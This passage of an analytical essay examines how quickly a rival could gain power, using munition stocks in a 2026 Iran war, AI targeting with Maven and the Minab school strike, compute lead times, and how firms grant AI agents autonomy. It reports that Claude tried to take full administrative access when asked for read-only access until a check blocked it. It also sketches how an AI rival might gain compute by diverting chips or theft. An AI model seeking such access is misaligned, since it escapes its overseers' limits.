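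$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ missiles}}{200 \text{ missiles a year}} = 5 \text{ years' production}.$$

Put another way, each day of the campaign used up about 47 days of output.

US forces also fired large numbers of Patriot and THAAD interceptors, which shoot down incoming missiles. The table's usage estimates come from CSIS, and *IISS Says Iran War Depleted US Missile Stocks, Straining Pacific Commitments* (2026) reports them alongside the prewar stocks.

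| Missile | Used in 39 days | Share of prewar stock | Recent output | Years of output used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk | over 1,000 | about a third | under 200 a year | over 5 |
| Patriot | 1,060–1,430 | 45–61% | about 325 a year for US forces | 3.3–4.4 |
| THAAD | 190–290 | 53–81% | 96 a year | 2–3 |

In May 2026 CSIS estimated that all three stocks would take three years or more to recover. The Navy asked for 785 Tomahawks in its budget for the year starting in October 2026. CSIS expects the first to arrive in March 2030, after 34 months of production, which implies a wait of about seven months for the contract. Later deliveries would restore the stock to its prewar level by the end of 2030.

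Extra money now would not help much, because it takes time to expand factories and build such complex weapons. How much a government ordered years ago matters more. US forces also fired over 1,100 JASSM air-launched cruise missiles, yet CSIS expects that stock to recover within months. The Air Force had been buying nearly 500 a year for a decade, and many were already on the way. Over a similar period, the government bought an average of only 86 Tomahawks a year.

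Long lead times therefore favour the side that knows when the war will start. A government planning an attack in 2030 can order its missiles in 2027, while its victim may not place large orders until the attack begins.

### How long a stock lasts

If a side starts with $S$ missiles, fires $u$ a day and receives $f$ new ones a day, its stock lasts

$$\frac{S}{u - f} \text{ days}.$$

The United States had roughly 3,000 Tomahawks before the war and fired about 26 a day. Raytheon, which makes them, aims to be able to produce more than 1,000 a year. The table shows how long 3,000 missiles would last at the actual rate of fire and at twice that rate.

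| | 200 made a year | 1,000 made a year |
|---|---|---|
| 26 fired a day | 118 days | 129 days |
| 52 fired a day | 58 days | 61 days |

With five times the production, the missiles last only 11 days longer at the actual rate of fire, while firing twice as fast uses them up about 60 days sooner. A side can open fast by using existing stocks, but production limits how long it can keep up that pace. Faster targeting alone lets the army do more damage early but uses up the stock sooner. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that because Maven has sped up artillery fire, units will run out of ammunition quickly unless the army also speeds up resupply. They propose using AI to plan deliveries, which should help when shells are in the wrong depot but not when they haven't been made.

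A military can get around part of the limit by switching weapons. Once US and Israeli forces had weakened Iran's air defences, American planes could fly over much of the country and drop guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 each, compared with about $3.5 million for a Tomahawk missile. The bombs were far more plentiful, and CSIS judged that the United States had enough munitions for any plausible course of the Iran war, so a shortage of Tomahawks was unlikely to stop the bombing. Against an opponent whose air defences survived, planes could not safely get close enough to drop the cheaper bombs, and the stock of long-range missiles would matter much more.

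Interceptors are harder to replace with other weapons. In *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, published in July after fighting had resumed, Park finds no good alternative to Patriot and THAAD against ballistic missiles. The enemy also largely decides how fast interceptors are used, because the defender must fire at each incoming missile or accept a hit. Park puts the remaining stocks at under 1,000 Patriots and about 250 THAADs. The THAAD figure is higher than earlier estimates suggest, since firing 190 to 290 of 360 would leave 70 to 170. The true numbers are secret, so outside estimates are rough.

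In August an official called US stocks of key interceptors "extremely low", although analysts said the United States could still escalate to full-scale war (ABC News, *Crucial US missile stockpiles 'extremely low', official says*, 2026). By then companies were offering cheaper weapons and the Pentagon was signing new deals. Experts said neither would solve the problem immediately (Novelly and Williams, *There's no shortcut to replenish US munitions stockpiles*, 2026). By November some stocks were in good shape and a few were critically short (Park, *Munition Inventories*, 2026). Factories can expand drone production much faster, but cheap drones can't shoot down ballistic missiles.

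Using up missiles in one war also leaves a country weaker in the next. US forces in the Western Pacific rely on the same interceptors, and CSIS calls the years until stocks recover a "window of vulnerability" in a conflict there. Japan may have to wait longer for the 400 Tomahawks it has ordered, because the Pentagon wants to refill its own stock first. A country with several rivals therefore has a reason to hold back some missiles, even if using them could strengthen its opening attack against one rival.

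### Whether a fast opening can settle a war

The opening attacks on Iran killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran launched far fewer drones and missiles after the first four days, and by day 16 the Israeli military reported that 70% of Iran's ballistic missile launchers were out of action. Cooper says US forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region.

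They did not settle the war. Khamenei's son took over as leader, and by August the conflict had become a costly stalemate, according to Daily Sabah's *6 months into Iran war, costly stalemate looks most likely endgame* (2026). *Trump and Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (Nakhoul and Irish, 2026) reports that it was still deadlocked in mid-November. By then President Trump had come to believe more bombing would not change the outcome and could provoke attacks on Gulf energy sites. He was relying on a naval blockade to force concessions on Iran's nuclear programme. Iran continued to restrict the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf, where commercial traffic was still about 65% below its prewar level (Newsweek's *Trump's "status quo" with Iran is an admission of defeat* (2026)).

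Cooper may be right about the military objectives, because bombs can destroy launchers quickly. But the United States also wanted Iran's government to give up parts of its nuclear programme and stop threatening ships, which required either Iran's agreement or an occupation. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A blockade depends on economic hardship changing a government's mind, and better targeting software would do little to speed that up.

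This outcome fits the industrial position's prediction that a serious war would last for months, but not quite for the reason its defenders usually give. The United States had enough weapons to keep bombing. The war continued because Iran would not concede and could still threaten shipping with a few mines, drones and missiles. That supports Lindsay's argument about politics and adaptable enemies more than the argument about factories.

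An opening attack with weapons already in stock can be decisive. O'Connor points to the American invasions of Grenada and Panama in the 1980s, which succeeded fairly quickly. Earlier in 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with some help from Claude. In each case the attacker could achieve its immediate aim by force, without waiting for the other side to agree.

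Much also depends on how many essential targets the opponent has. If a rival depends on 20 sites that would take years to rebuild, and each takes ten missiles to destroy, the attacker needs 200 missiles, about 7% of the prewar Tomahawk stock, and can finish in a day. If the rival instead depends on 20,000 small boats, mines and drone workshops, no existing stock of cruise missiles would be enough. Iran's power to disrupt shipping was closer to the second case. An AI system that runs in a few large data centres might be closer to the first, although its owner could defend the data centres, keep copies of the system elsewhere or threaten nuclear retaliation.

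Iran's weakness makes it hard to say how a war between more equal sides would go. A stronger opponent could slow the attacker and use up its stocks sooner by shooting down more aircraft, bombing missile depots and feeding false information to the targeting software. But if each side could hit 1,000 targets on the first day, each might fear losing its weapons before it could fire them. That would strengthen the incentive to strike first that Rong and Hu described and make existing stocks more important in the opening hours than they were in Iran. The war also isn't a test of hyperwar, in which machines would make almost all the decisions.

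### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor writes that the strike killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. In other reports, the number of children killed is at least 123.

Press reports citing US officials attribute the US strike on an Iranian school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. A Bloomberg investigation, summarised in Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), adds old satellite images and staff cuts. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the cuts affected the people responsible for preventing civilian harm, and that American personnel knew within hours that they had hit a school.

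The Bloomberg account relies on officials who described an internal Pentagon review. Outsiders cannot check the review's findings because the Pentagon has not published them. An investigation began in March, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded the results in July. The Pentagon had not released them by 26 November.

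Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. So the headlines that the Pentagon blames AI are overstated. Even if staff relied too heavily on Maven, the cause could be the software, their training or their orders, and the public evidence does not show which.

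Cooper has also said that humans will always make the final decision on what to shoot. That can be true even if nobody has time to check the facts behind a target. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, somebody has to approve one every 86 seconds on average. If 20 people each spent 12 hours only reviewing targets, they would have about 14 minutes per target. The Pentagon hasn't said how many people reviewed targets that day or how long they spent. In 14 minutes, an analyst can compare a building with a photograph, but may not have time to discover that the photograph is years old, order a new one and study it.

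However, staff could have reviewed the targets on Central Command's long-standing list in the months before the war. If the school was on that list, old data and missing staff explain the strike better than the speed of the opening attack does. Minab is therefore fairly weak evidence that fast targeting makes checking impossible, and stronger evidence that a military can require human approval and still fail to check its targets.

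Such mistakes happened before Maven. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. But at the same error rate, an army that strikes more targets makes more mistakes. If one target in every 500 is wrong, it makes about three mistakes in 1,300 strikes and 26 in 13,000. If AI lets it strike ten times as many targets, it has to cut its error rate by nine tenths to keep the number of mistakes from rising.

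It is doubtful that AI reduces civilian harm by itself. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined early American experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the technology did so. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often result from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it merely copies existing practice. Lewis wants militaries to assess the effects of AI-assisted operations afterwards and to ask for software features that help prevent civilian harm.

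Assessing a strike afterward can prevent later mistakes, but only a check before launch could have saved the children at the school in Minab. Staff who learned within hours that they had hit it were already too late. More thorough checks need not slow a campaign much. If a proper review took two hours per target, 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, or about 167 people each working one 12-hour shift. That is less than a tenth of the 2,000 people in the 2003 targeting cell. Each strike would come two hours later, which could be too late to hit a mobile missile launcher but would make little difference for a building.

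## How long it takes to add computing power

US forces fired missiles at Iran faster than factories could replace them. Slow supply would similarly limit an AI rival's computing power. Computing power determines how many copies of a model a rival can run, how fast they work and how capable a successor it can train. It comes from specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs, and from the data centres that house, power and cool them.

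### From rented chips to new factories

A rival can get a little more computing power today but has to wait for construction to get a great deal more. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated the wait at each level of spending.

| What the company needs | Its investment in computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about zero |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
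| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

The dollar figures are what one company would spend on computing, so the $300 billion is an order too big for existing factories to fill, not the price of a new factory.

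Customers could rent chips almost immediately. Google Cloud took reservations between six hours and three days ahead, and customers could often get hundreds of chips, or a few thousand, for weeks or months. Companies that need tens of thousands of chips usually buy their own. A new design can take much longer than half a year to arrive in large numbers. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a series of forum posts, Nesov expects customers to install most units of a large Nvidia system only in 2029, although Nvidia has announced it for 2027.

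Construction times for data centres vary more. When Epoch AI made its estimates, the developer Crusoe was aiming to expand a campus in Abilene, Texas, to 1.2 gigawatts within two years of starting construction. Meta expected its Hyperion site, which would have more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four to five years.

Electricity can account for much of the difference. Epoch AI allowed two to three years for a large power plant, although big American plants have historically taken two to six. It reasoned that demand from AI might remove some of the obstacles, but demand has also created a queue for gas turbines. By the end of 2025 GE Vernova, one of the largest makers, had orders and reservations for about 80 gigawatts, and it planned to produce about 20 gigawatts a year from mid-2026. At that rate, a new customer would wait about four years.

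A data centre can use existing power plants instead, but then it needs a connection to them. The International Energy Agency reported in 2025 that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies. A site beside a substation with power to spare avoids most of that wait. It still needs large transformers to change the voltage, and in mid-2025 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for one at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years.

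Chip factories take longest. Even upgrading one requires machines that mostly come from one Dutch company, ASML, which delivers them 12 to 18 months after the order. Installing them and fixing production faults brings the total to about two years. Epoch AI estimates that a new factory takes about three years to build, plus time for permits and planning. A government that ordered one today in response to a crisis would get no chips from it until about 2031.

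Epoch AI concludes that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds roughly a year to the lead time. OpenAI's stock of computing power was worth over $15 billion in 2025 and was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would reach a trillion dollars around 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer lead times to delay that until about 2035.

That forecast depends partly on Epoch AI's assumption that investors expand in steps and wait to see what each step earns before paying for the next. A government that feared losing a war would not wait for those earnings. It could order the power plant, the chips and the factory at the same time, but it would still have to wait until the slowest of the three was ready.

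### Why the steps overlap

A builder can order transformers while lawyers apply for permits and crews pour concrete, so the total time is less than the sum of the lead times. A project takes as long as its longest chain of dependent steps, which project managers call the critical path, so shortening any other step saves no time.

Suppose a company wants a 300-megawatt data centre. It needs six months for permits and then 15 for the building. The grid connection takes 36 months, the transformers 30 and the chips six, and the company can order all three at the start. Once everything is on site, installing and testing the servers takes three months. The total is

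$$T = \max(6 + 15,\ 36,\ 30,\ 6) + 3 = 39 \text{ months}.$$

The same steps would take 96 months if done one after another. The next table shows what the company could gain by changing the plan. From the third row on, each change is added to the previous ones.

| Plan | Time to completion | What the company waits for |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 39 months | Grid connection |
| Construction takes half as long | 39 months | Grid connection |
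| Original construction time, but gas turbines on site after 12 months | 33 months | Transformers |
| Transformers from somebody's spare stock | 24 months | Permits and building |
| An existing building, ready in four months | 15 months | Turbines |
| Rented turbines, ready in two months | 9 months | Chips |

These durations are invented, though most are close to the estimates above. An AI system would not speed up this project by designing the building in a day, but it might save years by finding spare transformers or an empty factory. Better planning therefore saves a lot of time only when the builder has an option that avoids the queue.

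Work on buildings at the same site can also overlap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images and company documents to track a data centre that the Chinese company Huawei is building in Inner Mongolia. Each building takes about two years from the start of its shell to full operation, but four should be running by late December 2026, 38 months after crews began clearing the land. The structure of one building was nearly complete in February 2025, but Epoch AI did not judge the building operational until May 2026, 15 months later, after workers had added the missing cooling towers.

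### Colossus and the local votes

The best-known fast build is Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI set up in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. xAI installed more than 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days, while Epoch AI considers two years typical for a project of that size.

It did this by taking over an empty appliance factory and bringing in gas turbines on trailers, so it did not have to wait for a new building or a full grid connection. Chips alone usually take about half a year to get, so the company had probably secured them before the 122 days began or got them ahead of other customers. The 122 days therefore exclude some of the preparation, as do the 22 seconds in which criminals hand over access to a network.

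Other builders can copy the method only while empty factories and spare turbines are available. It also drew opposition from environmental lawyers, who counted 35 turbines at the site in spring 2025, before the county had issued a permit for any of them. In July the county permitted 15.

Opposition to data centres has since spread beyond Memphis. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*.

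How much a lost vote delays a project depends on the critical path. In the example above, an extra year of arguing over permits wouldn't delay the project, because permits and construction would then take 33 months and the company has to wait 36 for the grid anyway. But if voters reject the site after a year and the company has to apply for a connection somewhere else, it finishes after 51 months instead of 39. A determined national government could also stop local votes from slowing construction. At Horinger, builders demolished whole villages to make room.

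### How long China's gap could last

*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that the Horinger site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Cottier and Bye counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units can remove, and inferred how much power the servers use. From this and estimates of Huawei's chip sales, they estimated that the site has about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each about 0.76 times as powerful as an H100, and a few thousand older chips.

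Horinger has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre in the world, although the uncertainty in Cottier and Bye's estimate means the share could be anywhere from about 3% to 12%. They thought only two other Chinese sites were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. That is a 1.74-fold increase in 18 months. If the site kept growing at that rate and Colossus 2 never added another chip, Horinger would catch up after

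$$18 \times \frac{\ln 14}{\ln 1.74} \approx 86 \text{ months},$$

or about seven years. One site can't stand for a country, since China could build many of them. But the national figures also suggest a long wait. By the end of March 2026 Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips, according to Epoch AI's sales estimates. All of them together would equal about 60% of Colossus 2.

China is short of chips, not electricity. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how China's huge expansion of electricity supply could help it narrow the gap. But extra electricity helps only once there are enough chips to use it, and export controls keep Huawei from buying the best manufacturing equipment. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of computing power is about a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's and considers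 it unlikely to catch up by 2030.

AI chips depend on high-bandwidth memory, a fast type of memory that Chinese factories still make in small quantities. Smuggling would not solve this shortage. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

### Gaining computing power without building

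The best objection to treating computing power as a slow, industrial quantity is that the lead times above matter much less if a rival can get what it needs from chips that already exist. The Chinese case supports this objection. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that China's models could fall up to nine months behind their competitors, so they have stayed within months even though China is many years behind in chips.

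One reason is that China rents computing power abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian summary of a South China Morning Post report, puts the foreign computing power that China uses remotely at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026. That is 12 times Horinger's capacity, and more than all the 910C chips Huawei had sold by March. The figure could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

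A change of policy could have a similar effect. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million H200s, a later Nvidia chip, to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An official can sign an export licence in an afternoon, but Nvidia would still have to make and ship the chips, and China would need data centres to house them.

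Governments can also withdraw permission they have given. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, Chinese companies had kept up by using smuggled Nvidia chips, renting chips just outside China, and training their own models on the outputs of American models. In November 2026 the US government and the American AI companies moved to block all three.

A company with plenty of chips can also expand training quickly by moving chips from other work. If it uses a quarter of them for training and the rest to serve customers, it could quadruple its training within days by turning the customers away. It can do this only once, and the loss of income would soon hurt an ordinary firm. A state at war, or an AI system that did not care about the company's income, might accept that loss. Even without an emergency, Epoch AI expected that leading companies could expand training about fivefold a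 year for another year or two after 2025, partly by giving it a larger share of their chips.

Theft is faster still. A thief who copies a finished model gets the result of months of training without owning the chips that trained it, but still needs chips to run many copies. Intruders can also run their own work on other people's machines until the owners notice.

### Better software

A rival with better training methods can do more with the same chips. Magic, a company with few chips, says in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading Chinese open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation, at a cost of around $500,000. The saving in computation ranged from 15-fold to 127-fold, depending on the test and the comparison model. Magic ran these tests itself and compared its method only with open models, whose developers may lag behind the leading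 American companies.

A fiftyfold saving looks large enough to cancel a fourteenfold shortage of hardware. It can do so only if the leader lacks the same method. In rough terms, where $H$ is a side's hardware and $S$ is how efficiently its software uses it,

$$\frac{\text{follower's effective power}}{\text{leader's effective power}} = \frac{H_f}{H_l} \times \frac{S_f}{S_l}.$$

With a fourteenth of the hardware and a fiftyfold advantage in software, the follower would be about 3.6 times ahead. Once the leader adopts the method, the follower falls back to a fourteenth of the leader's level. How long the advantage lasts depends on secrecy, and companies struggle to keep an idea secret when employees can take it to a new job.

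Sharing a method may even widen the gap. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses improvements that help more as training runs get bigger. In one invented example, a technique saves 10% of the computation in a small run but 75% in a very large one, so the side with more hardware would gain more from the same idea. Davidson thinks this effect would probably not do much to slow an explosion of progress driven by software alone. That claim is about how fast AI improves and doesn't settle whether the side with less hardware can keep up.

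Much of the gain in efficiency has come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two multiply, efficiency improved about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a follower with one-fourteenth of the leader's chips would need about four years to make up the difference if the leader made no progress. The results may differ for the largest models. Data can also be copied overnight, so a rival that stole a good training set might gain several years of this progress at once.

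### The sevenfold acceleration at OpenAI

Recent evidence concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next. A perplexity of three means the model predicts about as well as if it were guessing among three equally likely options. Pretraining loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The evaluation group METR then analysed the figures. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses 13 models, all tested on OpenAI code that they had not seen in training. Until February 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, and after that by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. The yearly fall in perplexity rose from about 2% to about 14%.

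If the training method stays the same, each further reduction in loss takes more computing power than the last, so one would have expected progress to slow. OpenAI cannot have achieved the improvement by deciding in February to build more data centres, because those would still be under construction. The time it takes to add hardware therefore does not set the pace of AI progress from month to month.

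Better software may not have been the only cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and train on chips it already had but had not fully used. On this account, the company was drawing on a stock built up over years, much as US forces did with their Tomahawks, and the pace should slow once the stock is used up. The user offers this as the default explanation and does not claim to have proved it.

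The earlier figures fit that account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models got much better in that time, but mainly through later stages of training. The sevenfold figure is so high partly because pretraining had improved so little during that period.

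There are also doubts about the measurement. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord has worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact, though Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two broader indexes of AI capabilities show no such break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

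The finding therefore weakens the claim that a rival must add computing power to improve, but it gives little evidence of how far a rival can go without it. Researchers need chips to test new ideas. A rival that wants to run a million agents at once also needs enough chips to do so, even if better software lets each chip run more of them.

### What could change in days, months and years

| Time | Changes in relative computing power |
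|---|---|
| Days | A side moves its chips from customers to training, rents a few thousand more, or steals a finished model. It can also lose rented chips to a cut-off, or a data centre to an attack. |
| Months | A side fills an existing building with chips, as at Colossus, or trains a new model with better methods. A government opens or closes the export of chips. |
| Years | A side adds large new data centres, power plants and transmission lines. Chip factories take four to five years, and a country under export controls may need longer to make its own leading chips. |

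Within days, what can change is mostly who controls the existing chips and what the chips are used for. Such changes could decide a short contest, particularly if one side had kept much of its computing power in reserve. A contest lasting several years would depend more on construction, much of which would already have been determined by orders the two sides placed years earlier.

A side can also lose computing power much faster than it can add it. Suppose a country owns a million chips and rents another million abroad. If the foreign government cuts off access to the rented chips, the country loses half its computing power within hours. If its own stock grows by 40% a year, it needs about two years to get back to two million chips.

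## How quickly firms and states let AI systems act

A rival with plenty of computing power still has to connect its AI systems to something they can act on. Inside a firm or an army, an AI system normally needs its owner to give it both access, such as a bank password or a link to a drone, and the authority to use it. A system that breaks into other people's computers can take access without permission.

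| Level of authority | What the AI system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Suggests something, and a person does the work | A chatbot that drafts a letter |
| Action with approval | Prepares each step and waits for a person's consent | A coding agent that asks before running a command |
| Action within limits | Acts alone inside set rules and refers exceptions to a person | An agent that can refund customers up to $50 |
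| Free action | Uses money, code or weapons as it judges best | An agent that chooses and makes a fund's investments |

Surveys use other scales, so sorting their findings into these levels takes some judgement.

### Wide use, mostly for advice

More than a billion people use AI, and most of them probably use it for advice. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

Businesses report less AI use than workers do. According to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026), 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025. That month, 17.3% of businesses told the US Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. By early October 2026 the share was 24.6%, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share averaged 40.7% over the latest six surveys,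 as Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*.

In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 18% of American firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI around the start of 2026. They also found that two thirds of the firms using AI did so only to help people with their tasks, and that these firms were least likely to use it in distribution, production and sourcing. AI systems would therefore have fewer openings to move goods or run factories than to do other work in these firms.

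Estimates of AI use vary widely between surveys. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on jobs or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

### Agents that wait for approval

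Developers who deployed AI agents in 2025 mostly kept tight control of them. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed the builders of 86 such systems for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) and found that 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Two thirds could take minutes or longer to respond, because they mainly did background work such as preparing insurance requests for doctors. Teams said that even these slow agents were about ten times as fast as people. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, so the 68% may not hold for agents in general.

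*Agentic AI in Industry* (2026) describes a similar pattern at 12 companies. Seven used AI only as an assistant for programmers. Four gave agents small, well-defined tasks and had people check the results, and one let several agents pass work to one another. A company's ability to limit its agents' inputs and outputs mattered more than how capable the agents were.

Users let AI agents act without approval more often as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they were still watching its work. Across other companies' agents that run on Claude, a person appeared to be involved in 73% of actions, and only 0.8% looked irreversible.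 Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see everything its customers' systems did.

People often give approval without much thought. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests. Most requests are harmless, so to test how people respond to a harmful one, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automatic check by an AI model blocked 89% of the same commands. Among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests, about 5% refused. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic sells the product that includes the automatic check.

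An approval step is worth its cost if

$$p\,d\,C > c,$$

where $p$ is the chance that a command is dangerous, $d$ the share of dangerous commands that the reviewer catches, $C$ the damage one would do and $c$ the cost of a review. Say one command in 1,000 is dangerous and would cost $10,000, and a review takes 30 seconds of an engineer's time, worth 83 cents. A reviewer who catches 13.6% saves an average of $1.36 per command, so the review pays. A tired reviewer who catches 5% saves 50 cents, and it doesn't.

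If the automatic check is already running, the engineer adds even less. In Anthropic's test, people caught only six dangerous commands that the automatic check had missed, which would be worth about six cents per command. If a mistake cost $100 million instead, those six catches would be worth about $570 per command, easily enough to justify keeping even this weak human check. Firms therefore have good reasons to drop human approval for routine work, but much weaker ones for weapons or a bank's largest payments.

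### One change of default

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made the automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, replacing a default of asking the user before each action. The new default applied that day to everyone who had not chosen a different setting. The system lets Claude Code act without asking first, but blocks commands that look destructive or irreversible and goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row. Anthropic gave large organisations more time to review the change.

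Limits on AI agents matter because an agent may seek more access than its task needs. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, and an automatic check stopped it. In an organisation without such a check, a tired reviewer might have approved the request.

### What banks allow

British financial firms use AI widely but rarely let it act freely. The Bank of England surveyed them with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates financial firms, for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Adoption had reached 86%, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption*. But only 2% of firms gave AI agents a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to carry out trades within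 a year, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions by itself, according to the same summary.

This caution applies to agents that work out for themselves what to do, but firms have long let simpler trading algorithms buy and sell without human approval.

Surveys differ widely on how much autonomy financial firms give AI. CIO Dive cites a Cloud Security Alliance report that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those gave them autonomy, or 58% of all firms. Differing definitions probably explain much of the gap between 58% and 2%, since an agent that sorts emails without asking may count as autonomous but not as highly autonomous. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) describes a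 survey of 300 bank executives sponsored by the software companies SAS and Microsoft. In it, 10% said their banks already let AI make credit or risk decisions by itself, and 76% expected this to happen at scale within five years.

### Maven from 2017 to 2026

Armed forces disclose much less than banks. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) reports that only two of the 11 US combatant commands, which run operations by region or function, gave a substantive answer when reporters asked about their use of the Maven targeting system. Contracts and official statements about Maven still provide enough information for a rough timeline.

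| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2017 | The Pentagon launches Project Maven to find objects in surveillance footage |
| 2022 | It splits the work between its mapping agency and its AI office |
| May 2024 | It signs a five-year, $480 million contract with Palantir for the Maven Smart System, at first for five commands |
| May 2025 | It raises the limit on the contract to nearly $1.3 billion |
| 28 February 2026 | The war on Iran begins, and US forces use Maven widely |
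| 9 March 2026 | Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg orders officials to make Maven a formal programme by the end of September |

The Pentagon took seven years to get from launching Maven to signing a contract that covered five commands. Less than two years later, in March 2026, every command was using it, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Use of a related image-analysis tool also more than doubled between January and May 2025, reaching 20,000 active users, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025).

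Maven's authority has grown much less than its use. A person still has to select the targets and weapons, a process the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, described as "left click, right click, left click". But each person may have less time to think. The head of the mapping agency said Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions about targets in an hour. If a 20-person team shared the work equally, each member would have 72 seconds per decision.

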